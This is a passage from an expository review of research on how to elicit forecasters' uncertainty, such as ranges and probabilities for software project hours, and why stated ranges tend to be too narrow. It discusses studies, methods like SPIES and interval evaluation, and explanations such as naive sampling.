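| Range, then rating | What are your lowest, highest and best figures? How sure are you that the actual hours will fall between the lowest and highest? | Both |
| Probability for every bin | How would you divide 100% among under 600 hours, 600 to 800, 800 to 1,000 and so on? | A distribution, which implies both |

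If the manager had one settled set of beliefs and could read answers off it accurately, the choice of method would make no difference.

### Scoring a point forecast

The confidence scale that Ellis-Braithwaite and colleagues use takes the least work. A stakeholder predicts one number and picks the description that best fits the evidence behind it. A score of 0.5, for example, means reliable calculations but no supporting evidence. Giving distributions would take much more work, because the benefit of a software feature depends on how well the feature performs, and the stakeholder would need a separate distribution for each level of performance.

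Ellis-Braithwaite and colleagues warn that no evidence or rule of thumb connects the descriptions to the numbers. The 0.75 for reliable secondary sources could as easily have been 0.6 or 0.9, and the choice can change decisions when users multiply predicted benefits by their scores. Suppose one feature should save 20 hours a week with a score of 0.5, and another should save 12 hours with a score of 0.75. The adjusted savings are 10 and 9 hours, so the first feature ranks higher. If the score for reliable secondary sources were 0.9, the second feature would rank higher, with adjusted savings of 10.8 hours.

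They also suggest considering how accurate each person's earlier predictions were. A company with such records could replace the invented numbers with observed ones, for example by telling decision-makers that 60% of past predictions with a score of 0.75 came within 10% of the outcome.

People tend to round numbers they are unsure of, so a point forecast can hint at the forecaster's confidence even without a score. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, tested this by having 40 people read 40 facts with four-digit answers, none of which ended in zero. After a two-minute break, the participants tried to recall 20 of the answers and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 10. About half of the answers they gave ended in zero.

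Less rounded answers tended to be more accurate, with an average rank correlation of 0.22. The correlation between confidence ratings and accuracy was only slightly higher, at 0.27. Precision was still correlated with accuracy after Welsh and colleagues adjusted for stated confidence, with an average correlation of 0.18 among people who rounded at least some answers. But the seven people who never rounded had an average error of 23%, compared with 13% for everyone else. A precise figure is therefore a reason to trust a forecast only if the forecaster sometimes gives round ones.

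The participants could rank their answers by reliability, but not well. If practitioners judge their forecasts about as well as the participants judged their memories, a confidence score will be a weak guide to which forecast is most accurate.

### Asking for a range

Interval production, in which the forecaster receives a probability and states a range, is the most common way to elicit uncertainty. Practice improves the ranges only slightly. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Connolly and Dean in which student programmers gave 98% intervals for the effort their tasks would take. The intervals contained the actual effort 60% of the time. Training and explicit attention to the minimum and maximum raised this to about 70%.

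Some of the shortfall may come from reading people's answers too literally. Welsh and colleagues point out that a person who answers "100 to 500" probably doesn't mean exactly those limits. If they rounded to the nearest hundred, the intended range could run from as low as 50 to as high as 550. Welsh and colleagues find that allowing for rounding makes a 9% difference to calibration, which is much smaller than the usual gap between 90% and the hit rate.

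More seriously, people may pay little attention to the probability in the question. Jørgensen and colleagues interviewed software professionals who had given minimum and maximum figures for their work. The professionals did not seem to have seriously considered the difference between probabilities of 70%, 90% and 99%. Some treated their minimums and maximums as absolute limits, while others called them "almost certain".

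The researchers then ran an experiment with 105 students in an introductory programming course. Each student read a short specification for a task similar to ones they had done before and estimated how long they would need to write the program. Four groups received instructions that differed only in the confidence level of the range.

| Confidence level requested | Students | Median relative width | Width expected if the 50% group was right |
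|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 26 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 24 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 27 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

Students who had to be 99% sure gave ranges no wider than those of students who had to be only 50% sure. The expected widths in the last column assume a normal curve, which can't be exactly right for the 99% group, because a range centred on the estimate and 3.1 times as wide would start below zero hours. Even so, a 99% interval should be much wider than a 50% interval under any plausible distribution of programming time.

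The students never wrote the program, so the experiment can't show which group's ranges best matched its stated confidence. If a range of width 0.8 would have contained 50% of outcomes, the 99% group's ranges would have contained only about 44%. If the 99% group's ranges were right instead, the 50% group's were far too wide.

Each student saw only one confidence level. Jørgensen and colleagues expect that most developers would give a wider range for 99% than for 50% if they had to give both. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (2003), Hansson, Juslin and Winman had each participant give 50%, 75% and 100% ranges for the populations of countries, and the ranges widened as the level rose. Peterson and Pitz found something similar with confidence, which fell on harder tasks only when the same people also saw easier ones. People seem to know that a higher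 probability calls for a wider range, but not how wide a 90% range should be when they have nothing to compare it with.

Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) showed that people who are asked for a range at a given confidence level don't necessarily have that much confidence in it. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, participants gave ranges for quantities such as the population of Spain at a set level, such as 90%. When the researchers asked how often those ranges would contain the true value, the same participants gave much lower figures, such as 50%.

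Given these results, a low hit rate doesn't necessarily mean that people misjudge how reliable their ranges are. If someone's 90% intervals contain the truth half the time, and they say so when asked, they know roughly how reliable their ranges are. Their error was giving a 50% range when asked for a 90% one. Consistent with this, Budescu and Du (2007) report that people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals were about right, and their 50% intervals were too wide. This would happen if people gave much the same range whatever confidence level they were asked for.

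### Asking for each limit separately

Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for the two ends of a range separately. People gave one number that they thought had a 90% chance of being below the truth, then another that had a 90% chance of being above it. This leaves 10% on each side, so the two answers form an 80% interval. According to *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), people were less overconfident with this wording than when they gave a single 80% range. In one comparison, single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, and ranges made from separate limits contained it 57% of the time. Soll and Klayman also tried asking for a middle value, one that the truth was equally likely to be above or below, and this also reduced overconfidence.

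Teigen and Jørgensen took the idea further by asking one group for both limits, another for only the lower limit and a third for only the upper limit. Intervals built from the separate answers were again better. Forecasting in shorter time steps may have a similar effect. Jain and colleagues (2013) asked business students for 90% intervals for three financial indicators three months ahead. Students who first forecast one and two months ahead gave wider intervals for the third month than students who forecast only the third month.

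Asking for the two limits separately doesn't always help, however. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead, using several methods in random order. People's 90% ranges contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, whether they gave the limits together or separately. Limits given separately were about 10°F further apart on average, but a few people with extremely wide ranges raised that average.

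### Judging a range that someone else has chosen

In interval evaluation, the forecaster receives a range and states the probability that it contains the true value. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people evaluated ranges instead of producing them.

In the earlier experiment by Hansson and colleagues, twenty students produced ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 at each of three confidence levels (50%, 75% and 100%). Twenty other students then each received the ranges produced by one student in the first group. For each range, they read a statement that the country's population lay between the two limits, and rated the probability that this was true from 0% to 100%.

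Both groups had the same ranges and therefore the same hit rate, so only their probabilities could differ. The evaluators' average probability was about 10 percentage points above the hit rate, while the producers' confidence levels were much further above it. Hansson and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of similar countries that people call to mind.

One objection is that people may simply be more sceptical of a stranger's range than of their own. Hansson and colleagues partly addressed this by later asking the evaluators to produce their own ranges for the same countries. The evaluators were then about as overconfident as the original producers, so the original producers were not just an unusually overconfident group. Teigen and Jørgensen's participants also doubted ranges they had produced themselves.

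The evaluators' relapse shows that judging ranges well doesn't teach people to produce good ones. It also leaves a practical problem, because a planner who needs a 90% interval can't use the news that a particular range has a 65% chance of being right. Winman and colleagues proposed an adaptive procedure that arrives at a range through evaluation alone:

1. The planner picks the desired confidence level, such as 90%.
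2. A computer shows the forecaster a range around some starting value, say 800 to 1,200 hours, and the forecaster states its probability.
3. If the answer is below 90%, the computer shows a wider range. If it is above 90%, the computer shows a narrower one.
4. The process continues until the forecaster's answer reaches 90%.

Haran and colleagues report that ranges from this procedure showed less overprecision than ranges people stated directly. But when people went back to stating ranges, they made them too narrow again.

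People who assign probabilities to given ranges can still be poorly calibrated. The two Denver weather forecasters who did this with fixed ranges were overconfident even though they knew their subject well, whereas Hansson and colleagues had students guess the populations of countries.

### A range followed by a rating

If people tend to give the same range whatever confidence level they are asked for, one solution is to let them choose a range and then ask how sure of it they are. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested such a method in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. In the usual three-point procedure, the researcher sets a confidence level, and the expert gives lower and upper limits to match it, along with a best guess. In the four-step procedure, the researcher sets no confidence level and instead asks experts how confident they are in the range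 they gave.

An analyst can then widen or narrow the range to the confidence level a decision requires, so the manager never has to imagine a range at that level. If the manager gives 800 to 1,300 hours and is 70% sure of it, a normal curve centred on the middle of that range implies a 90% interval of about 653 to 1,447 hours. This assumes that the 70% is sound and that the curve has the right shape.

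Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies in which experts made predictions in their own fields. In two of them, with 21 and 24 participants respectively, experts in epidemiology and public health predicted rates of infectious disease. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

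This is much better than the hit rates in most earlier work, but those came from different people answering different questions. The last two studies allow a more direct comparison of the procedures. In them, the four-step version did better by 0.61 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The estimate is very imprecise because there were so few experts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 (almost no benefit) to 1.18 (a very large benefit).

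### A probability for every bin

Haran and colleagues' method, SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), divides all the possible values into bins and has people give a probability for each, instead of asking about one range. The probabilities must add up to 100%. People therefore have to consider extreme values they might otherwise have ignored, even if they give them a probability of zero.

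A computer can then work out an interval for any confidence level. Suppose the manager gives these answers:

| Hours | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 600 | 3% |
| 600–800 | 12% |
| 800–1,000 | 35% |
| 1,000–1,200 | 28% |
| 1,200–1,400 | 12% |
| 1,400–1,600 | 6% |
| Over 1,600 | 4% |

To find a 90% interval, the computer starts with the most likely bin, 800 to 1,000 hours, and adds neighbouring bins until it gets as close as it can to 90% without going over. Here the bins from 600 to 1,400 hours add up to 87%. The computer takes the remaining 3% from the more likely of the two neighbouring bins, 1,400 to 1,600 hours. That bin holds 6%, so the computer adds half of it, and the interval runs from 600 to 1,500 hours.

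Haran and colleagues compared these derived intervals with 90% intervals that people stated directly.

| Forecast | Participants | Hit rate, stated directly | Hit rate, derived from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh, a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

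The bins raised hit rates every time, and in Pittsburgh they eliminated overprecision. The temperature results depend heavily on luck, because everyone in an experiment was forecasting nearly the same thing. The actual highs were all between 67°F and 73°F in Pittsburgh and between 31°F and 40°F in Washington. An unusually hot or cold spell could have changed most people's results at once. The question about presidents avoids this problem because its 16 different answers were spread across the twentieth century.

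The middles of the derived intervals were not significantly closer to the truth in any of the experiments. For the presidents, people's hit rate rose because their intervals were twice as wide, averaging 36 years instead of 18. These people needed wider intervals, but Haran and colleagues did not test whether the widest ones went with the largest errors.

The number of bins also affected the answers, although it should not affect what people believe about the weather. In the Washington experiment, some people had ten main bins to fill in and others had twenty. People with ten gave a probability above zero to 4.2 bins on average, and people with twenty gave one to 6.4. The increase wasn't enough to make up for the smaller bins, so people with twenty gave narrower intervals.

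### Whether filling in bins makes people less sure

Hu and Simmons argue in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* that the bins may widen intervals without changing what people believe. Someone who sees empty bins may feel obliged to put a few per cent in each, even in those for values that seem impossible. Even if only some participants did this, the derived intervals would be wider on average and contain the truth more often.

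They therefore measured confidence the same way for everyone. Participants first made a best guess. Some then filled in a distribution across bins, some gave a 90% interval, and others did neither. Everyone then rated their confidence in the original guess and stated the probability that it was right or within a set margin. If filling in the bins made people less certain, those who did so should have given lower confidence ratings and probabilities.

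In the first of ten preregistered studies, 511 people predicted the winners of four American football games. In the second, 583 football fans predicted how many points a team would score and stated how likely the team was to score within five points of their prediction. They could also take 20 cents for certain or bet on their prediction for a chance at 40 cents. Other studies asked people to predict the preferences of other participants.

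Filling in the bins of a distribution usually made people more confident and sometimes made no difference, although Hu and Simmons had expected to confirm that it reduced overconfidence. The result held whether people made their best guess before or after filling in the bins, whether the question required a precise or a rough answer, and whether the true answer was extreme or moderate. In three studies, Hu and Simmons changed the task to try to lower confidence, but the changes had no effect or raised it further. The last two studies suggested that confidence rose because people reinforced what they already believed as they spread probabilities across the bins.

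The empty bins can't easily explain one result from Haran and colleagues. People who had used SPIES for eight presidents later gave wider intervals for the other eight when asked directly, averaging 21 years instead of 16. This suggested that the exercise had changed how they thought about the problem. Hu and Simmons ran a test of this effect that they consider cleaner, and could not reproduce it.

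The two sets of experiments may conflict less than they appear to, because Haran and colleagues measured ranges, while Hu and Simmons measured confidence in a best guess. Filling in bins may both widen people's ranges and raise their confidence in their best guess, as extra information did in Peterson and Pitz's experiments. This could be true whether or not the wider ranges reflect what people believe.

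Hu and Simmons also have direct evidence that the two measures are only loosely related. In the second football study, people who reported more confidence were more willing to bet on their prediction (a correlation of 0.28). The width of the interval people stated was almost unrelated to betting (−0.05), and the width derived from the bins was only weakly related (−0.11). Hu and Simmons conclude that intervals are a poor way to measure overconfidence. A planner therefore can't infer from a narrow range that the forecaster would bet money on the figure in the middle.

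The best method therefore depends on what the planner wants. A planner setting a reserve for overruns may well get a better range from bins, even if some of its width comes from the layout of the form. But bins are unlikely to make an overconfident manager reconsider an estimate of 1,000 hours.

### Software professionals and a fixed range

Most of these experiments used questions about general knowledge, weather or sport. Jørgensen's *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* describes an experiment that compared production and evaluation on software estimates. The researchers paid 29 experienced developers and project managers from a Norwegian e-commerce company to take part and divided them randomly into two groups.

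Everyone first estimated the most likely effort for each task. The production group then gave a minimum and maximum that they were 90% sure would contain the actual effort. The evaluation group stated the probability that the actual effort would be between 50% and 200% of their estimate, which is 500 to 2,000 hours for an estimate of 1,000. The researchers took the 50% and 200% limits from a NASA handbook for software managers.

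The participants trained by estimating the effort for ten real projects, with data on five similar ones to guide them. After each estimate, they learned the actual effort. After the training, the researchers asked them to reflect on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. The participants then estimated the effort for 30 improvements that a large telecommunications company had already made to its software, again learning the actual effort after each one.

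| Tasks | Production: stated | Production: hit rate | Evaluation: average stated | Evaluation: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| 1–10 | 90% | 64% | 73% | 67% |
| 11–20 | 90% | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| 21–30 | 90% | 81% | 71% | 73% |

The evaluation group was well calibrated from the beginning. The production group improved with feedback, but its ranges were still too narrow after 30 tasks and ten training projects. Evaluation also did better in a later trial on real projects in two companies.

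The evaluators had an easier adjustment. If they noticed that about 70% of their earlier tasks fell within the range, they only had to say "70%" for the next one. A producer with the same record had to work out how much wider to make the next range. Jørgensen suggests that memories of past projects suit the evaluators' question better. A manager who remembers that one project in ten overran by more than half can directly state a 10% probability of such an overrun. To state a 90% maximum, the manager has to find the overrun that only one project in ten exceeded and apply it to the new estimate.

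The professionals Gruschke and Jørgensen studied were far too confident about the same 50–200% range on their first tasks. They were estimating work they were about to do themselves, and they had no data on similar tasks or training projects to consult. The participants in the larger experiment were estimating work that other people had already finished, which may have made it easier to treat each task as one of many. The form of the question can help people use a record of past errors only if they have one.

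The evaluators also got only the overall level of their probabilities right. Neither group could tell which of its estimates were more accurate, and the correlations between stated uncertainty and error were close to zero. Jørgensen thinks the tasks were too similar, and came with too little information, for anyone to rank them well.

These professionals could put a realistic probability on a given range around their estimates, at least on average, but could not say which estimates were less reliable. Their overall level of confidence was unrealistic only when they had to choose the limits of the range themselves. These results are nearly the opposite of the common claim about practitioners.

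Jørgensen recommends that someone other than the estimator choose the figures to ask about, based on the decision at hand. If a company would lose money on a contract that took more than 2,000 hours, its managers should ask how likely the project is to exceed 2,000 hours. They can use the answer directly to set the bid, and the estimator doesn't need to produce a range.

### Newer ways to build or repair a range

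Some decisions still need a range. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool that builds one without asking for direct estimates. The user makes a series of relative choices, and the tool tracks the values those choices have not ruled out. In four experiments on perception, general knowledge and forecasting, the tool led to much less overconfidence than eight methods that required direct estimates. It also produced more accurate best guesses, which SPIES did not.

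Another recent proposal, which requires no software, is to write down an intuitive range first, without worrying about its probability, and then widen it by a fixed factor. Forecasters who try to allow for their own overprecision know that their ranges are usually too narrow, but can't tell how much they have already widened the one they have in mind. In Alpert and Raiffa's results, the intervals that should have contained the truth half the time did so about a third of the time. For a normal curve, going from 33% to 50% means making the interval about 1.5 times as wide. Tripling the new width gives an approximate 95% interval.

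The forecaster does this with ratios instead of differences when a quantity can't be negative. Suppose the manager's intuitive range is 800 to 1,250 hours, which is 1,000 divided and multiplied by 1.25. Raising 1.25 to the power of 1.5 gives about 1.4, so the 50% interval is roughly 715 to 1,400 hours. Cubing that ratio gives a 95% interval of about 365 to 2,730 hours, which many managers would find uncomfortably wide.

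The factor of 1.5 is right only for people whose intuitive ranges contain the truth a third of the time, and Alpert and Raiffa noticed that people differ. If a forecaster's intuitive ranges already contained the truth 50% of the time, applying the factor would produce "50%" intervals that contained it about 69% of the time. Each forecaster would need a record of past ranges and outcomes to find the right factor.

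## Theories of why stated ranges are too narrow

Multiplying ranges by a fixed factor works well only if they are all too narrow by about the same proportion, which depends on the cause. Psychologists have proposed several causes, with different implications for how wide people's ranges are overall and how they rank by width.

### Too few remembered cases

Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) proposed in *The naïve intuitive statistician* that people accurately describe the few cases they know but treat them as if they represented the whole population. Juslin and his colleagues call this naive sampling.

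Hansson and colleagues set out the steps in an early version of the model, using a question about the population of Burma. A person who doesn't know the figure remembers that Burma is in Asia and thinks of the populations of a few other Asian countries. The person then uses the lowest and highest of those figures for a range certain to contain the answer, and the middle half of them for a 50% range.

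A manager might base a range on similar past projects. Suppose five come to mind, which took 700, 850, 1,000, 1,250 and 1,600 hours. A range of 700 to 1,600 hours feels safe because it covers all five. But a new project could fall below the lowest value, in one of the four gaps between values, or above the highest. If it is the same kind of job, then over many such forecasts it is equally likely to land in any of these six places. Four of them are inside the range, so ranges set this way will contain the outcome only 67% of the time.

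The same reasoning works for any number of cases, *n*. With the new project there are *n* + 1 values, and each is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. The new project falls outside the range only if it is one of those two, which has a probability of 2/(*n* + 1), so the probability that it falls inside is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). This holds for a distribution of any shape if ties are rare and the cases are independent draws from the same population.

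| Cases recalled | Chance that a new case falls between the lowest and highest |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 7 | 75% |
| 19 | 90% |

To give a sound 90% interval this way, the manager would have to remember nineteen similar projects. Researchers usually find that people's 90% intervals contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time, which is what we would expect if people recalled two to four cases and used the full range of those cases as their interval.

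A small sample usually misses the extremes, so it is less spread out than the population, and its centre usually differs from the population's. Hansson and colleagues estimate that a 50% interval based on four cases would contain only 39% of the population even if its centre were right. Allowing for a misplaced centre reduces this to 34%, close to the 33% that Alpert and Raiffa's participants achieved.

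Hansson and colleagues also simulated the process with the populations of 188 countries. In each of two million runs, the computer picked a country, drew three to seven others from the same continent and built ranges from their populations. When it drew three, the ranges meant to always contain the first country's population did so about half the time, as the formula predicts.

### Why a given range is easier to judge

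A person who evaluates someone else's range can count how many of the same few cases fall inside it. If the range is 25 to 60 million and one of four remembered Asian countries falls inside it, the person estimates a 25% chance that the range contains the true value. A single estimate based on four cases may be far off, but such estimates are not systematically too high or too low, so the errors largely cancel over many questions.

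When people produce a range, they fit its limits to the cases they remember, so they can't use those cases to tell that the range is too narrow. People evaluating a range from another source can, because some of the cases they remember may fall outside it. They are still slightly overconfident, because the country they are asked about, such as Burma, is never among the countries they remember.

The simulation predicted almost no overconfidence in evaluation, but the real evaluators were overconfident by about 10 percentage points. Hansson and colleagues suggest that this happened because producers and evaluators had thought of some of the same countries. If both had recalled exactly the same ones, evaluation would have had no advantage over production.

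That explanation does not easily account for Teigen and Jørgensen's finding that people doubt 90% ranges they have produced themselves. If those people had relied on the same memories to set their ranges and to judge them, the ranges should have seemed safe. They may have thought of new cases when judging the ranges. Or being asked how often their ranges would contain the truth may have made them think about their general record at such tasks, which is not part of the model.

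### Evidence that people rely on a few cases

A researcher can make the model fit almost any hit rate by choosing the number of remembered cases, so the model needs support from evidence about memory. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) provide some in four experiments on point estimates. Participants sometimes guessed values they knew to be the least likely, as further questions showed. This is expected if people answer from a few remembered cases, which will sometimes be unusual ones, but not if they consult a summary of the whole distribution. Computer models that drew samples limited by short-term memory predicted the data from all four experiments better than models that stored a summary. In one experiment, people also relied on whether they recognised a value, which the researchers had not predicted.

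*Are All Data Created Equal?*, a later study of the same model, points out that this way of answering works well only if people can retrieve enough undistorted data from memory, and that little research had tested whether they can. A manager who remembers mostly disasters has a sample that is biased as well as small, and the formula doesn't account for bias.

A limit on short-term memory might also explain why McKenzie and colleagues found hardly any difference between the hit rates of experts and novices. Hansson and colleagues expected experts to be better calibrated because experts have larger samples. But an expert who knows hundreds of cases may still think of only four or five at once. Those cases will be more relevant than a novice's, so they will lie closer together and closer to the truth, but their range will be just as likely to contain the answer. This matches McKenzie and colleagues'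 results for percentages.

The model also fits Peterson and Pitz's suggestion that extra facts widen ranges by bringing more possible values to mind. The distance between the lowest and highest of three cases drawn from a normal distribution averages about 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for five cases. A forecaster who thinks of more cases therefore gives a wider range and is better calibrated, without becoming less sure about the project.

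Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, extend the idea beyond memories of past cases. They propose that people hold a distribution of beliefs but can only draw possible answers from it. Someone who briefly sees 24 dots might think of five possible counts and give the second-lowest and second-highest as a 60% interval. The five counts divide the range of possible answers into six gaps, and if the person's beliefs are sound, the truth is about equally likely to fall in each. The interval covers only two of the gaps, so it will contain the truth about 33% of the time.

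Zhu and colleagues also assume that successive ideas resemble one another. That should make ranges narrower still, because five similar ideas span a smaller range of values than five independent ones. *The samplr package*, which describes software for running such models, keeps Juslin and colleagues' assumption that people stop after a fixed number of samples when they make an estimate.

### Doubt about the distribution itself

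Soll and colleagues argue that people give ranges that are too narrow because they don't widen them enough to allow for doubt about whether their data apply to the case they are forecasting. For example, a manager with records of several hundred projects doesn't have to rely on a few memories, but if the records come from another company, the manager can't be sure that the same average applies.

Suppose projects vary around their average with a standard deviation of 200 hours, and the manager's estimate of that average is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 150 hours. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the total standard deviation is 250 hours. A 90% interval should then be plus or minus 411 hours. A manager who considers only how much projects vary will give plus or minus 329 hours, which has a hit rate of 81%. If the standard deviation of the estimate is 300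 hours instead of 150, the hit rate of the same interval falls to 64%.

People might state ranges that are too narrow because they underestimate how much projects vary or overestimate how well they know the average. They might also recognise their ignorance but not realise that it should widen the range. Soll and colleagues designed three experiments to find out which of these happens.

In the first, 594 online participants considered a randomly chosen case from a large US city, such as one worker's commuting time or one household's income. They used sliders to divide the probability among bins of possible values. The researchers told about half of them the city's median, which should have made them less uncertain about where the distribution lay.

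Soll and colleagues measured how concentrated people's probabilities were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every bin gets the same probability and 1 if a single bin gets all of it. They compared the concentration of each participant's answer with that of the actual distribution and with the concentration that the participant's knowledge justified. To find the justified concentration, they took the participant's ordering of the bins from most to least likely and looked up how many real cases each bin held.

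| Concentration (Gini coefficient) | Median not given | Median given |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' answers | 0.437 | 0.433 |
| Actual distribution | 0.403 | 0.406 |
| Justified by participants' knowledge | 0.212 | 0.266 |

People were nearly right about how much quantities such as commutes and incomes vary. But they knew so little about which values were common that their answers should have been much less concentrated, and they overestimated the chance that a case would fall in their favoured bins by an average of 10 percentage points. Learning the median made their answers more accurate but didn't change how concentrated they were, so calibration improved only because people's knowledge came a little closer to justifying their certainty.

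In their second experiment, Soll and colleagues tested whether participants had not been thinking about how much they didn't know. They told some of the 672 participants the most common bin for the first three questions, then announced that they would stop doing so. Losing such a useful hint should have made people spread their probabilities more widely, but it had no measurable effect.

#### Knowing about the doubt but misusing it

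The third experiment, with 960 participants, separated the two parts of the judgment. One group estimated the percentage of workers in a city, such as Atlanta, who were in the most common of five bins for commuting time, whichever bin that was. The other group picked the bin they thought was most common and gave the probability that a random worker would be in it. Unless people are certain they picked the right bin, the second group's figure should be lower.

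The average answers to the two questions were almost the same, at 42.4% and 41.0%. The first was close to the truth, because the most common bins held 41.0% of cases. But the bins that people picked held only 28.0%. In effect, people reused their good estimate of how bunched the population was to answer a question that also depended on their own knowledge.

Some participants also rated how confident they were that they had picked, or could pick, the right bin. Those who picked a bin took their doubt into account. Soll and colleagues estimate that among people who were "not at all confident", those who picked a bin gave probabilities 14 percentage points lower than the other group gave for the most common bin. But among people who were "extremely confident", those who picked a bin gave probabilities 15 points higher. Confidence can't justify the higher probabilities, because even someone who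 is certain of the bin should give the same answer to both questions.

Soll and colleagues think that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty instead of combining them. Suppose someone believes that 40% of workers are in the most common bin and is 90% sure which bin that is. The probability that a random worker is in the chosen bin must be between 36% and 40%, but averaging 40% and 90% would give 65%. Participants' answers were also too high, though usually less extreme than that. Only participants who were "not at all confident" gave well-calibrated probabilities.

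These experiments are better evidence for a mechanism than a low hit rate alone, because they show what people believed about the population as well as how they answered. But the participants were members of the public earning small bonuses, and Soll and colleagues leave open whether experts used to assessing risk make the same mistake.

### Random error in the limits

People could also have low hit rates if their ranges were the right width on average but the widths varied at random. For a typical bell-shaped distribution, narrowing one range loses more hits than widening another by the same amount gains.

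Suppose a manager's correct 90% interval is always plus or minus 329 hours, but the manager states an interval half that wide half the time and one and a half times that wide the other half. The average width is correct, but the narrow intervals contain 59% of outcomes and the wide ones nearly 99%, so the overall hit rate is 79%. If the widths are off by 25% in each direction instead of 50%, the hit rate is 87%.

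Random error of this kind can explain part of a shortfall, but it would have to be enormous to explain the usual results. For 90% intervals to have a hit rate of only 50%, half of them would need to have no width and the other half would need to be twice as wide as they should be. The effect is also weaker at lower confidence levels. The manager who halves some intervals and widens others by half would have a hit rate of about 48% with 50% intervals, well above the 33% in Alpert and Raiffa's results.

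Soll and Klayman (2004) reached a similar conclusion from people's answers. They found that variation in the widths of the ranges could produce some overconfidence, but the main cause was that the ranges were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. On a normal curve, an 80% interval that narrow would contain the truth about 39% of the time.

Comparing a forecaster's average range width with the average size of their forecast errors helps to separate random errors in width from a systematic shortfall, because the random errors largely cancel in the averages and the shortfall remains.

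### Distributions that are too wide

Most explanations of low hit rates assume that people's distributions are too narrow. Moore, Carter and Yang (2015), in *Wide of the mark*, tested this using chance events with known distributions. One was a ball falling through a Galton board, where it bounces down rows of pegs into one of the bins at the bottom. Balls land most often in the middle bins, and statisticians can calculate how many to expect in each. People's distributions were systematically too wide.

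Soll and colleagues mention a similar earlier result. In 1985, Nisbett and Kunda asked students to estimate how a hundred of their peers would answer questions about attitudes and habits, such as how often they went to concerts. The estimated distributions had standard deviations about 10% larger than the real ones.

Yet the hit rates on the chance devices were too low, because a distribution can be wider than the real one and still be in the wrong place. Soll and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical forecaster of finishing times in the 2016 Boston Marathon, who spreads the probabilities more evenly than the real times were spread but is still far too confident. The forecaster gives the highest probability, 38%, to a time of five to six hours. Only about 8% of runners finished in that time, while 58% took between three and four hours.

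This is compatible with the idea that people don't widen their distributions enough to allow for doubt. People who know that they don't understand a Galton board may widen theirs somewhat, but by less than their errors warrant. Soll and colleagues expected to find the same with commutes and incomes, but didn't. People's distributions there were slightly narrower than the real ones on average. Without the median, they were too concentrated for incomes (0.418 against an actual 0.282) and not concentrated enough for temperatures (0.514 against 0.600). Whether people's distributions are too wide seems to depend on what they are estimating, but people were overconfident on every topic.

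Naive sampling has more difficulty explaining why the distributions were too wide. A few remembered balls would usually be less spread out than all the balls, so people should give ranges that are too narrow. If they instead judge how likely each bin is, their errors should average out. The model may not apply here, since someone who has never seen a Galton board has to reason about it instead of recalling past results. *Wide of the mark* reports that experience reduced the excess width, which is consistent with this explanation.

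Random error could contribute too. A forecaster can't give a bin less than zero, so mistakes about a bin that almost never receives a ball are mostly overestimates, which add probability to the edges of the distribution.

The choice of bins may also matter, as it did in Haran and colleagues' temperature forecasts. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin studied beliefs about random samples and found that the choice of bins had large effects on the probabilities people gave. It changed some of their results, but systematic errors remained after they allowed for it.

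Ranges were not too narrow in one experiment with a simpler chance process. Participants in *The Fake News Effect* (2020), a study of motivated reasoning, gave 50% intervals for a number that a computer would draw at random from 0 to 100. The intervals contained the number 54.6% of the time, compared with 46.6% on political topics and 42.0% on a question about performance. People don't need to recall past draws or wonder where the distribution lies to answer the random-number question, so naive sampling and neglected doubt both predict little or no shortfall. The study's own explanation is that people want to believe certain answers, which doesn't apply to a random number.

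The wording of a question can also change how wide people's distributions are. *Wide of the mark* reports that people's distributions were too wide, but less so when the question presented the uncertainty as a lack of knowledge instead of as chance. Soll and colleagues cite related work by Tannenbaum and others, who found that people give more extreme probabilities when they see the answer as something they could know. A manager who thinks "I know this project" may therefore give a narrower range than one who thinks "projects like this vary", even if both have the same facts.

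### Effects on the order of forecasts

Researchers developed these theories mainly to explain hit rates, so their implications for ranking are inferences. In the simplest case, a forecaster makes every range 40% as wide as it should be. The ranges then stay in the same order from narrowest to widest, as in the earlier example of halved intervals. The common claim about practitioners depends on this pattern.

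Under naive sampling, the widths of the ranges would rank projects by risk less reliably. If a manager recalls five cases for each project, more volatile projects will get wider ranges on average, but each width will also depend on which five cases come to mind. A project with three times the standard deviation of another will get the narrower range only about 3% of the time. With a ratio of 1.5, as for standard deviations of 300 and 200 hours, this happens about 23% of the time. If the manager draws cases from the same general pool of past projects for every project, the widths will differ only by chance and won't show which project is riskier.

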